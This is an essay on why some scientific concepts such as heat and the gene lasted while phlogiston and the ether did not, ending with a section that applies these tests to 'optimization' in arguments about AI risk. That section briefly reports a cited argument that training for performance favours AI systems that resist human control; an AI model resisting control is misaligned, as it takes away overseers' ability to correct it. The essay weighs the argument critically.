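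Believers in phlogiston also made predictions definite enough to fail. In 1790 and 1791 several German chemists claimed that freshly made mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier must have used calx that had absorbed water from the air. In Berlin, Sigismund Hermbstädt repeated the experiment many times in front of witnesses, sometimes with calx his opponents had sent. Each time, he collected oxygen weighing as much as the calx had lost. Most of his opponents attacked his results at first, but their resistance weakened within months.

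Cavendish's version was harder to refute. He wrote in 1784 that it would be very difficult to determine by experiment whether his opinion or Lavoisier's was truer. The equation above shows why. If we call W − φ "oxygen", then a calx is metal plus oxygen, water is hydrogen plus oxygen, and we don't need to mention phlogiston. To prefer Cavendish's version on the evidence, chemists needed a way to detect phlogiston apart from the gases it was supposed to explain, and he didn't offer one.

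### Two defences of phlogiston

In *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, the philosopher James Ladyman (2009) argues that phlogiston theory deserves more credit than it usually gets. He argues that it described some of the world's causal structure correctly, and that some of its main terms can be taken to refer to real things. For example, "dephlogisticated air" can be taken to refer to a gas that Priestley had in bottles. The correct structure includes the claims that burning and rusting are the same kind of process and that smelting reverses it. Priestley used this structure to predict that a gas that burns would also turn a calx back into metal.

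One objection is that chemists who used the word "phlogiston" didn't share a single theory. Kim (2008), in *The ‘Instrumental’ Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that French chemists accepted phlogiston for several other reasons, including that they could obtain it through practical operations. The theory that Ladyman praises may therefore be tidier than anything most of them believed. This does little to weaken Priestley's prediction, which needed only the part about smelting. A more serious problem is that the theory's structure is partly backwards. The original theory said that a calx gains material with weight when it becomes a metal, but it actually loses some to its surroundings, so the theory would have misled anyone who used it to predict weights.

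Chang goes further than Ladyman. In his 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, he argues that chemists in the 1780s had no compelling reason to choose between phlogiston and oxygen, and would have done better to keep both. He thinks phlogiston might have led chemists sooner to the concept of energy and the discovery of electrons. The comparison with electrons has some merit, since a metal that rusts gives electrons to oxygen, much as it was supposed to give off phlogiston.

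Kusch objects that only one version of phlogiston, a fluid with no measurable weight, could have led to electrons. Cavendish and Kirwan, the best chemists on that side, had at various times identified phlogiston with a gas they could weigh. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on links between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's chemistry suited his research better. Kusch also points out that 69 authors in France had accepted the main parts of Lavoisier's system by the end of the 1790s, while only 6 had kept resisting after 1789. These numbers don't prove that the 69 were right. But Kusch's point about the different versions is strong, because chemists can't be blamed for giving up a theory that hardly any of them held.

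Chang and Kusch also disagree about why phlogiston lost. Chang thinks chemists were already coming to see substances as combinations of building blocks, which they could track by weight. Phlogiston was an older kind of thing, a "principle" that gave other substances their properties. *The Absolute Existence of Phlogiston* reports that phlogiston's defenders feared Lavoisier's reliance on weight would destroy chemistry's own concepts of substance and quality. Kusch replies that Lavoisier did much to create the new approach, so its popularity can't explain his success. On both accounts, phlogiston lost its place in a chemistry that tracked ingredients by weight.

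### Waves, and the medium they were supposed to need

The ether had even more impressive successes. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a competition held by the Academy of Sciences in Paris on diffraction, the way light spreads around edges. He treated light as a wave and calculated the brightness at any point by adding up small waves from every unblocked part of the main wave. These small waves reinforce each other when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive out of step.

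One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He worked out that, if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, tried it with a small metal disc and saw the spot. (Giacomo Maraldi had seen one about a century earlier, but Poisson and Arago don't seem to have known.)

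Suppose a distant light shines on a disc 2 mm wide, with a screen one metre behind it. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves from all round the edge arrive there in step and make a bright spot. At a point 0.14 mm to one side, the distances to the nearest and farthest points of the edge differ by about 2 × 1 mm × 0.14 mm ÷ 1,000 mm, or 280 nanometres. That is about half a wavelength of green light, so waves from those two points cancel, and the bright spot is therefore tiny.

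This calculation needs a wavelength and a rule for adding waves, but not the ether that Fresnel believed the waves travelled through. Predictions about the ether itself were much less successful. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, as waves in ordinary solids can, so physicists pictured the ether as an elastic solid, even though planets moved through it without slowing down. Elastic solids also carry waves that vibrate along their direction of travel, but nobody found light of that kind.

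Fresnel also made a correct prediction from the medium, so the successes did not all come from the waves. In 1818 he supposed that the ether is n² times denser inside a transparent material than in empty space, where n is the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the material. He thought that moving water carries along only its extra ether, so the light should gain a fraction (n² − 1)/n² of the water's speed. For water, n is about 4/3, so the fraction is 7/16, and water flowing at 7 metres per second should speed light up by about 3 metres per second.

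Hippolyte Fizeau tested this in 1851. He sent two beams of light through tubes of moving water, one with the current and one against it, then recombined them to produce a pattern of bright and dark bands, or fringes. If one beam falls behind by a full wavelength, the pattern shifts by one fringe. Fizeau measured a shift of 0.23 fringe, compared with about 0.20 expected from Fresnel's formula and 0.46 if the water carried all of its ether along.

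So a physicist in 1851 could fairly have said that an experiment had confirmed a prediction about the ether itself made 33 years earlier. But there was reason for doubt, because n differs slightly between colours, so the ether in the water would have to move at a different speed for each colour at once.

In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used a mechanical model of the ether to help develop his equations for electricity and magnetism. The equations implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel as waves. Using other people's electrical measurements, he calculated that these waves would travel at about 311,000 kilometres per second. Fizeau had measured the speed of light as about 315,000, and Maxwell concluded that light was a wave of this kind. In an 1865 paper, he derived the waves without relying on his mechanical model. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz used electric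 sparks to produce waves several metres long, detected them across a room, and showed that they reflect and bend as light does.

When physicists moved from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's, they gave up the elastic solid but kept much of the mathematics. The philosopher John Worrall describes this continuity as "one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*). Maxwell still thought the waves needed a medium, but Hertz would have got the same result with or without one.

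### A search for the Earth's motion

If the ether filled space and stayed still, the Earth should be moving through it at about 30 kilometres per second, its speed around the Sun. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion in Cleveland, Ohio. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along paths at right angles, and reflected them back to recombine and form interference fringes. They mounted the mirrors on a stone slab floating in mercury so they could turn the apparatus smoothly. Repeated reflections made each path about 11 metres long.

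Let D be the length of a path, c the speed of light and v the speed of the Earth. Then v/c is about 1/10,000, and v²/c² is about 1/100,000,000. The expected shift follows in four steps:

1. Suppose one path points along the Earth's motion. The light has to catch up with a mirror that is moving away, then returns to meet one that is coming toward it. The delay on the way out is larger than the saving on the way back. Through the ether, the light travels about 2D(1 + v²/c²).
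2. On the other path, the light travels at a slight slant, because the mirror moves sideways while the light is on its way. The distance is about 2D(1 + v²/2c²).
3. The difference is Dv²/c², or 11 metres ÷ 100,000,000, which is 110 nanometres. The light had a wavelength of about 550 nanometres, so one beam falls behind by 0.2 of a wavelength.
4. A quarter turn of the slab swaps the two paths, so the other beam now falls behind by the same amount. The fringes should shift by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

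Michelson had tried a smaller version of the experiment in 1881. He overlooked the slant of the light's path in the second step, so the true expected shift was only half of what he had calculated and too small to distinguish reliably from experimental error.

The new apparatus was much better, but the expected shift didn't appear. Michelson and Morley reported in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected one (0.02 fringe), and probably less than a fortieth (0.01 fringe). The shift is proportional to the square of the Earth's speed through the ether, so that speed was probably less than about 5 kilometres per second, a sixth of the Earth's speed around the Sun.

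Michelson and Morley recognized that the Sun's own motion might have cancelled the Earth's on those days in July, and planned to repeat the test every three months. They never did, but others repeated it with better equipment. *The Michelson-Morley Experiment* lists an upper limit of 0.0004 fringe from 1927.

In the same 1887 paper, Michelson and Morley describe Fresnel's claim about ether in moving water as "fully proved" by Fizeau's experiment and their own repetition of it, but conclude that his other claim, that the ether outside transparent materials stays at rest, is false. The Earth may have dragged the nearby ether along with it, as George Stokes had proposed. But to explain why astronomers have to tilt their telescopes slightly to allow for the Earth's motion, Stokes needed assumptions that the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had shown to contradict one another.

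### An ether with nothing to do

Lorentz found a way to keep an ether at rest. In 1892 he proposed, as George FitzGerald had in 1889, that objects shrink slightly in the direction in which they move through it. If the first path shrinks from D to D(1 − v²/2c²), the light on it travels

2D(1 − v²/2c²)(1 + v²/c²) ≈ 2D(1 + v²/2c²),

which is the same as on the other path. For an 11-metre path, the necessary shrinkage is 55 nanometres. Nobody could measure it with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too.

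Lorentz had a reason for this besides saving the ether. Maxwell's equations implied that electric forces change when their source moves, and he thought that the forces holding solids together might change in the same way. The proposal could also be tested in new ways, since glass that shrinks in only one direction might bend light differently in different directions. Lord Rayleigh looked for this effect in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904, and neither found it. In 1904 Lorentz extended his theory to explain these results too. By then, his equations implied that the Earth's motion through the ether would have almost no detectable effect in any experiment.

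In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same equations from two principles. One is that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed in a straight line. The other is that light in empty space always travels at the same speed, however its source moves. The Michelson–Morley result follows because, for someone moving with the apparatus, light travels at the same speed along both paths. Lorentz's shrinkage also follows, because observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time, and so about where an object's two ends are at a given moment. Einstein wrote that the ether would prove "superfluous".

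In 1907 Max von Laue showed that Einstein's theory also explains Fizeau's experiment. Speeds don't simply add in this theory, and its rule for combining them means that moving water adds 1 − 1/n² of its speed to the light's. This fraction equals Fresnel's (n² − 1)/n², and it can differ for each colour without difficulty. Fresnel had derived the right formula from the ether, which later physicists found unnecessary.

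Lorentz's later theory and Einstein's shared the same equations, so no experiment distinguished them. An ether at rest was supposed to give physicists a standard for deciding what was really moving, but in Lorentz's theory they could never use that standard. In 1920 Einstein suggested that people might still call space itself an "ether", because it has physical properties in his theory of gravity, but he added that the ideas of motion and rest didn't apply to it.

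So nobody in 1783 or 1851 could have known from predictive success alone that these concepts wouldn't last. Defenders of "goal" and "optimization" would need more than a few correct forecasts to show that their words belong with "heat" and "gene". Phlogiston and the ether did eventually fail as explanations of their predictive successes. Chemists found that the metal gained weight, when the original theory predicted a loss, and the best revision of the theory gave them no way to find phlogiston on its own. Physicists looked for motion through the ether and didn't find it, so the ether's only remaining property was a state of rest that nobody could detect.

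## Which features separate the concepts that lasted from those that did not

Scientists kept the words "heat" and "gene" and dropped "phlogiston" and "ether", though all four had helped them make correct predictions. Philosophers have proposed several tests for which parts of a successful theory will last, mostly while arguing about whether a theory's success is evidence that it is true. Scientists can apply some of these tests to a concept while they are still using it, but others only after a better theory has arrived.

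### Success in prediction

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) argued that successful theories need not be close to the truth, and that neither approximate truth nor reference to real things explains success in the way realists supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces his list of thirteen once-successful theories that he counted as false, including phlogiston, caloric, vital force, and the light-carrying and electromagnetic ethers. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful theory whose main terms refer to real things, there were about six whose main terms don't.

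Two of the thirteen are rival theories of heat, one treating it as a fluid called caloric and the other as a vibration. Physicists gave up both in their original forms but kept the concept of heat, so we can't count failed concepts by counting failed theories. A theory can also be unsuccessful even when its terms refer to something real. Lu's *Handout of Laudan’s “A Confutation of Convergent Realism”* gives early atomic theories in chemistry as an example.

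Laudan's opponents can set a stricter standard for what counts as a success. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos gives a theory no credit for fitting a fact if people used that fact to build the theory or adjusted the theory to fit it. Newton's theory gets credit for the tides, which people already knew about, because he hadn't used them to build it. Psillos gives extra weight to predictions of unknown facts, and leaves out sciences that had no settled background knowledge yet. For heat, that knowledge included the impossibility of perpetual motion. These rules remove the four humours of ancient medicine from Laudan's list, but Psillos accepts that caloric and the optical ether stay on it.

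The same standard does little to separate the concepts that lasted from those that did not. Heat and energy pass, since James Thomson used both Carnot's account of heat and the ban on perpetual motion to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. The gene passes because geneticists used it to predict a fourth linked group in fruit flies. But phlogiston and the ether, which scientists abandoned, also pass, on the strength of Priestley's experiment with lead calx and Fizeau's with moving water. Vital force fails because its believers' clearest prediction, that chemists could never make organic compounds from minerals, was wrong. Biologists kept the concept of life even though it led to almost no predictions.

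*A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers 2013) presents new cases against the link between success and truth, including the Titius–Bode law, a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. Taking the Earth's distance as 1, the formula puts Mercury at 0.4 and the other planets at 0.4 + 0.3, 0.4 + 0.6, 0.4 + 1.2 and so on, doubling the added number each time. It gave 19.6 for a planet beyond Saturn, and in 1781 astronomers found Uranus at 19.2. It also gave 2.8 for a gap between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers found the dwarf planet Ceres in 1801. By then the formula had as good a record of advance predictions as many respectable theories, but its next prediction was 38.8, and Neptune turned out to be at 30.1.

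### Equations that outlive their theories

John Worrall, who described the continuity between Fresnel's optics and Maxwell's as one of structure, thinks that structure is what we should trust in a successful theory. One of Fresnel's equations shows what he has in mind. When light that vibrates parallel to a glass surface strikes it, the reflected wave is weaker than the incoming one by the factor

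sin(i − r) ÷ sin(i + r),

where i is the angle of the incoming ray and r the angle of the ray inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. If i is 60° and the glass is ordinary window glass, r is about 35°, and the factor is 0.42. Brightness goes with the square of the wave's size, so about 18% of the light reflects. For Fresnel, the size of the wave measured the motion of particles of ether. For Maxwell, it measured the strength of an electric field. The equation and the 18% are the same in both theories.

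Henri Poincaré had used this example in 1900, when French intellectuals were claiming that science was bankrupt because its theories never lasted. He answered that Fresnel's equations express real relations, and that only the images people attach to them change.

The idea that structure survives a change of theory describes what happened in optics well, but it doesn't separate lasting concepts from discarded ones. Carnot's limit on engines and Sturtevant's gene map outlived the theories around them, but Fresnel's equations also outlived the ether, and even phlogiston theory left behind the claim that smelting reverses burning. We can use retained structure to decide which statements to keep, but the words in them may still change.

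The philosopher Kyle Stanford also doubts that an equation's survival always means much. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford 2003) gives the example of Francis Galton's law of inheritance. Galton held that half of a person's inherited material comes directly from the parents, a quarter from the grandparents, an eighth from the great-grandparents and so on. His fractions still give correct averages for some traits in freely mixing populations. But geneticists don't think the fractions describe how inheritance works, because everything a child inherits comes through its two parents. If Galton's law counts as retained structure, then trusting a theory's structure only means expecting its formulas to turn up again somewhere with another meaning.

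### The parts that did the work

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos think that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory that produced it. Kitcher separates "working posits", which scientists use when they solve problems, from "presuppositional posits", which apparently have to exist for the solutions to be true. He puts the ether in the second group. Psillos thinks this is too easy, since Kitcher seems to identify the parts that didn't contribute to a theory's success by looking at which ones scientists later dropped.

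Psillos offers a more exact test. Suppose a hypothesis H, together with other assumptions, yields a prediction. H was essential if the other assumptions can't yield the prediction alone and no other available hypothesis could replace H. Any replacement must be motivated independently of the prediction, so nobody can just write the prediction into it. Critics objected that this is vague about which replacements count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Vickers and Mario Alai answer with a simpler rule, that H deserves no credit if it helped only because it implies a weaker claim that would have been enough for the prediction.

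By this rule, we don't credit caloric with Laplace's speed of sound or the ether with Poisson's bright spot, because both calculations needed only weaker claims. Fresnel's prediction about moving water is harder to judge, because he derived it from the density of the ether. Without the ether, the weaker claim that remains is nearly the prediction itself, and no one in 1851 had another reason to believe that claim.

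Stanford objects that people can identify the working parts only in hindsight. We look back from our own theory, call the parts that agree with it true, and then find that they were responsible for the success. Psillos replies that scientists made the distinction at the time, and that Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot were all cautious about the claim that heat is a fluid. But Stanford quotes Lavoisier saying that it is difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, material substance. He has two further examples:

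- Maxwell insisted in his 1873 treatise that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some medium or substance on the way.
- August Weismann, a German biologist, argued in 1892 that cells must receive different portions of the hereditary material as an embryo grows, since otherwise they could not become different kinds of cell. In fact nearly all of a person's cells contain the same DNA and use different parts of it.

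Each of them was a leading expert on his own theory, and each thought something was indispensable that the theory could do without. Einstein is a good example for defenders of the test. Before he had a replacement for Newton's theory of gravity, astronomers had used Newton's theory to account for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein accepted that success and made sure that his own theory included Newton's law as an approximation. So scientists can sometimes pick out the working parts of a theory in advance, but Stanford's examples show that they can't do it reliably. Stanford adds that Kitcher's version of the test fails to separate "ether" from "gene".

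### Schurz's correspondence theorem

Gerhard Schurz approached the question with logic instead of case studies. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, explains a theorem about an old theory and the theory that replaces it. It has four conditions:

1. The two theories share a vocabulary for describing observations, and the old theory succeeds in at least two different kinds of circumstance.
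2. The old theory contains a concept that it ties to a definite result in each kind of circumstance. The concept applies exactly when the result occurs, so one result can be used to predict the other.
3. The new theory makes the same predictions from one kind of circumstance to another, and needs its own theoretical concepts to do so.
4. Neither theory's account of what a thing is made of implies anything about which experiments people will perform on it.

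If all four hold, the new theory must contain a concept that applies to exactly the same things as the old one in all of those circumstances. The idea behind the proof is that the new theory has to explain why the results go together, and whatever it uses to explain this plays the same role as the old concept.

Chemists thought that a metal rich in phlogiston would turn into a calx when roasted and form a salt in acid. Anyone who had seen a metal form a calx could therefore predict that it would form a salt in acid. Modern chemists make the same prediction from how electropositive the metal is, meaning how readily it gives up electrons. Schurz concludes that "rich in phlogiston" corresponds to "electropositive" in this domain. The match is less exact than the theorem requires, because copper forms a calx but hardly reacts with hydrochloric acid.

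Vital force fails the second condition, at least in Driesch's version. Schurz compares such explanations to saying that some power wanted a thing to happen. If people assume a separate power or wish for each result, they can't use one result to predict another. Aristotle's physics has a similar fault, because it gives each kind of motion its own cause.

The theorem doesn't show that the new theory is true. To conclude that, Schurz must also assume that some approximately true theory of the right form is possible, even if nobody ever finds it. The theorem also allows the old theory to be completely wrong about what its concept consists of, as chemists were when they thought that a substance left the burning metal. It also allows for one old concept to have several successors that agree only inside the old domain. Schurz matches the amount of caloric in a body with the average energy of its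 molecules, which works for warming water, but in Carnot's engine the quantity that behaves like caloric is entropy.

Having a counterpart in a later theory doesn't guarantee that a word survives, either. Phlogiston has one, and chemists still dropped the word. Stanford would say that such a counterpart does little to vindicate the old theory, because nobody who trusted its description of phlogiston would have believed the right things about it. But the second condition is useful because scientists can check it without waiting for a successor theory, by asking whether a concept lets them predict one kind of result from a different kind.

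### Labels and carriers

Heat, energy and life name a phenomenon or a quantity, while phlogiston, vital force and the ether were proposed as causes. This difference almost separates the seven concepts into those that lasted and those that did not, and anyone could have noticed it in 1780.

Some posited causes did last, including genes, atoms and germs. A phenomenon concept is still safer than a posited cause because it claims less, though it can group the wrong things together, as "star" once did. Occasionally the phenomenon doesn't exist. From 1877, many astronomers drew networks of straight canals on Mars, which later proved to be mostly an effect of straining to see faint detail.

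A concept with few assumptions about causes is safer, but it usually predicts less. Knowing that "life" names something real tells us very little about what living things on another planet would do. People who want to predict more usually have to make claims about causes, which may turn out to be wrong, as the chemists' claims about phlogiston did.

### Measurements that agree

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. An error in one method is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in another.

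The French physicist Jean Perrin gave the classic demonstration. Around 1900 some good scientists still thought of atoms as a convenient fiction. Perrin set out to find Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (2 grams of hydrogen, for example, or about 29 grams of air). In one experiment he watched tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, floating in water. They didn't all sink, because the water molecules kept knocking them about. Instead they thinned out with height, as the air does above the Earth:

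1. With grains of one size, the number halved about every 6 micrometres. Air becomes half as dense about every 6 kilometres, which is a billion times as far.
2. If molecules and grains obey the same law, an air molecule weighs a billionth as much as one of these grains does in water.
3. A grain's weight in water was about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so an air molecule weighs about 4.3 × 10⁻²³ grams.
4. Dividing 29 grams by this gives about 6.7 × 10²³ molecules.

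By 1913 Perrin could compare more than a dozen results, some of them from other people's experiments. These are six of them:

| What people measured | Avogadro's number |
|---|---|
| How strongly gases resist flowing | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| How grains in water thin out with height | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| How far such grains wander | 6.9 × 10²³ |
| How a fluid near its critical point scatters light | 7.5 × 10²³ |
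| The spectrum of light from hot bodies | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| The helium that radium gives off | 6.4 × 10²³ |

The modern value of Avogadro's number is 6.02 × 10²³. Measurements using radium and yellow resin gave nearly the same number of molecules, which would be very strange if molecules did not exist. The philosopher André Lalande, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1913 that the agreement between these measurements had settled an old philosophical question.

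Energy passed the same kind of test. In 1845 James Joule reported how many foot-pounds of work it takes to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. His experiments had given 823 with electricity, 795 with expanding air, 774 with water forced through narrow tubes, and 890 with a paddle wheel. By 1850 he had settled on 772, close to the modern 778. The gene passed when the groups of linked factors matched the pairs of chromosomes, and again in the 1930s, when biologists could see bands on giant fly chromosomes and found the genes in the order that breeding experiments had given.

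Scientists could have seen problems with the discarded concepts before they had replacements. Charcoal nearly vanishes when it burns, which suggests that phlogiston is heavy, but metals gain weight when they burn, which suggests that phlogiston has negative weight. Observations of stars fitted an Earth moving through the ether at its full orbital speed, but Michelson and Morley's result didn't. Rubner found that food accounted for the energy his dogs used, which left none for a vital force to supply. Life is the doubtful case among the concepts that lasted, because two tests for it on Mars disagreed.

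Agreement between methods supports a concept only if the methods don't share a fault. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of researchers soon reported detecting it too. Nearly all of them judged by eye whether a faint light had become brighter. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism essential to the experiment, but the observers still reported the rays.

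### Definitions that coincide

Definitions that people reach independently can also turn out to agree. Before 1936 mathematicians had an informal idea of a computable function, one whose values a person could work out by following fixed rules, given enough paper and time. That year Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published exact definitions. Church used a system of rules for rewriting formulas. Turing imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. The definitions look nothing alike, and Turing found his before he knew of Church's, but he proved that they pick out the same functions.

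If both definitions had missed part of the informal idea, they would be very unlikely to have missed the same part. Kurt Gödel was not convinced by Church's proposal, but he accepted Turing's analysis. Nobody can prove that an exact definition matches an informal idea, but this is about as strong as the evidence for a match can be.

Few concepts have several definitions that all coincide. Temperature came close when the scale from Carnot's ideal engine agreed with the scale from gas thermometers. Morgan's generation assumed that four ways of identifying a gene coincided, but Benzer showed that they did not. The many definitions of life have never coincided. "Gene" and "life" both remain in use, so a concept can last even when its definitions disagree, but then there is no assurance that a result proved under one definition will hold under another.

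### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Even an exact concept gives wrong answers when people combine it with a false premise. In 1862 Kelvin used the finished theory of heat to calculate how long ago the Earth was molten. He assumed that it began at a uniform 7,000 °F (about 3,900 °C) and had cooled ever since as a solid ball, with heat creeping outward through the rock. The longer it cools, the more gently the temperature rises as one digs down. The age is

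t = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²),

where T is the starting temperature, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth. Kelvin took κ as 400 square feet per year and G as one degree Fahrenheit per 50 feet:

t = 7,000² ÷ (3.14 × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 98 million years.

Kelvin allowed for uncertainty in the measurements by giving a range of 20 to 400 million years for the Earth's age. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, eleven times the top of his range.

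Kelvin's physics and arithmetic were right, but the Earth's interior moves. Hot rock slowly rises and keeps the outer layers warm, so the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for far longer than he allowed. His former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that the Earth could be many times older if its interior carried heat better than its crust. Including radioactivity would have changed Kelvin's answer fairly little, because in a solid Earth only the heat from the outer hundred kilometres or so would have had time to reach the surface, though people often blame his error on not knowing about it.

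Other methods also supported Kelvin's estimate. He had calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for 100 million years, because he knew of no energy source that could have lasted longer. In 1899 the Irish geologist John Joly divided the amount of salt in the sea by the amount that rivers add each year and got 80 to 90 million years. These calculations roughly agreed, even though they used different evidence and each had its own false premise. Agreement between independent methods is strong evidence, but it can mislead, especially when later researchers know what answer to expect.

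Scientists have often gone wrong by applying a concept or measurement beyond the conditions in which it had been tested. Kelvin took measurements from the top kilometre or so of rock and applied them to the whole Earth, which is 6,400 kilometres in radius. Physicists who treated heat as conserved had tested this on jars of water and inefficient engines. Earlier tests of the ether could detect effects proportional to the ratio of the Earth's speed to the speed of light, but Michelson and Morley looked for a much smaller effect, proportional to the square of that ratio. Geneticists treated genes as indivisible until Benzer could detect much rarer exchanges within them. Biologists took a concept of life that worked well on Earth and used it to look for life on Mars. Phlogiston and vital force, by contrast, ran into trouble under familiar conditions, in experiments with balances and dogs respectively.

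Physicists applied the concept of energy further outside its tested range than any of the others, and it still worked. Around 1930, electrons from some radioactive atoms seemed to carry away too little energy, and Niels Bohr was ready to give up conservation of energy inside the atom. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an undetected particle carried the rest. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

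In physics, people can sometimes estimate in advance where a theory will fail. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, proposes that a theory's terms refer only to things that one can specify within the range where the theory is accurate. He illustrates the method with Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate g. Someone who suspects that the law fails at great heights can add correction terms:

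acceleration = g × (1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + ...)

Here z is the height, z₀ is the unknown height at which the law breaks down, and the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are assumed to be roughly 1 in size. Suppose measurements show that gravity is 0.03% weaker one kilometre up. Then z₀ should be about 1 ÷ 0.0003, or 3,300 kilometres. In Newton's theory the relevant distance is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, so the estimate is within a factor of two without using that theory. But the method needs equations and precise data. Rivat says that less mathematical sciences would need a looser version, and a concept with no equations has nothing to add correction terms to.

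### Which cases people remember

All of these tests rely on cases that historians and philosophers chose. Textbooks include the concepts that survived because students need them, and a few famous failures because they make good stories. People mostly forget the other failures, such as N-rays. So we can't use either the defenders' list or the critics' list to estimate what share of pre-theoretic concepts survives.

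Peter Lewis pointed out that this matters for Laudan's argument too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with invented figures, in which one theory in fifty is true, every true theory succeeds, and one false theory in twenty succeeds. Among 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones succeed. Only 29% of the successful theories are true, but success still raises a theory's chance of being true from 2% to 29%. With the same success rates, Laudan's ratio of six to one would appear if about one theory in 120 were true. Many successful theories can therefore be false because true theories are rare, not because success is worthless as evidence.

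Some philosophers have tried to measure how often scientific theories last. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted about 72% of them and had abandoned 15%. The result depends heavily on the sources, since a reference work that leaves out forgotten theories will make theories look durable. Ludwig Fahrbach argued that scientific work doubles every 15 to 20 years, so Laudan's examples come from the first 5% of it, and that scientists have abandoned hardly any of their best theories since. Brad Wray replied that someone could have made the same argument in 1890 or 1950, just before major changes. An argument from precedent would need figures for concepts that were in use before their theories, and none of these studies provides them.

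The table below has the same weakness, because it covers seven famous concepts whose fates everyone knows. A test that gave random answers would sort the four survivors from the three failures correctly once in 128 tries, and trying several tests makes a chance match more likely. Agreement between independent measurements fits the cases best. It deserves more trust than the tally alone would justify, because scientists can apply it in advance and there is a good reason why it should work.

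| Concept | Correct advance prediction | Structure kept | What it named | Independent measurements agreed | Definitions coincided | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Yes | Yes | Quantity | Yes, once separated from temperature | Yes, for temperature | Revised |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Quantity | Yes | Largely | Survived |
| Gene | Yes | Yes | Posited cause | Yes | No | Revised |
| Life | Almost none | No theory to keep | Phenomenon | On Earth, but not on Mars | No | Survived |
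| Phlogiston | Yes | Partly | Posited cause | No | No | Eliminated |
| Vital force | No | No | Posited cause | No | No | Eliminated |
| Ether | Yes | Yes | Posited cause | No | No | Eliminated |

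## Where "optimization" falls

Mathematicians had an exact meaning for "optimization" long before anyone worried about AI. To optimize a function f is to find the input x, from a set X of allowed inputs, that gives f its highest or lowest value. According to *Rethinking Optimization* (2025), anyone setting up such a problem must specify the variables, the function, the constraints, and the set of possible solutions.

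Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the example of a computer finding the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. Suppose it starts at x = 1, where the slope is 4x(x² − 2) = −4. The function falls as x rises, so the program moves x up slightly, to 1.004. It repeats this until the slope is almost zero and x is about 1.41421. Training a neural network works in much the same way, with billions of numbers to adjust instead of one.

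People can prove useful things about optimization in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) considers developers who choose among policies, which are complete ways for an AI to behave, by scoring each one with a measure that differs from what people want by at most ε. The policy with the best score is then at most 2ε worse than the policy people would most want. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.04, because the measure can overrate the chosen policy by 0.02 and underrate the best one by 0.02. This guarantee requires the error to be at most ε for every policy, but an error that is small for the policies developers tested may be much larger for the one that optimization finds.

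The argument for catastrophe also needs a second sense of "optimization". A program that computes √2 changes little besides its own memory, whereas the pessimists fear a physical system that pushes the world toward certain outcomes. For example, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training for high performance favours systems that resist human control, because control rules out some of the behaviour that performs best. A theorem about the maximum of f(x) cannot establish that a trained system will push the world in any direction. People tend to feel that they can recognize an optimizing system in this second sense, but there is no accepted formal definition of one, as Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, acknowledges in *Defining optimization*.

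### Ten bits or two

Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. You rank all the possible outcomes by how much the supposed optimizer prefers them, then work out what share are at least as good as the one it reached:

optimization power in bits = −log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

Reaching the best of 1,024 outcomes scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. Reaching the second best of eight scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

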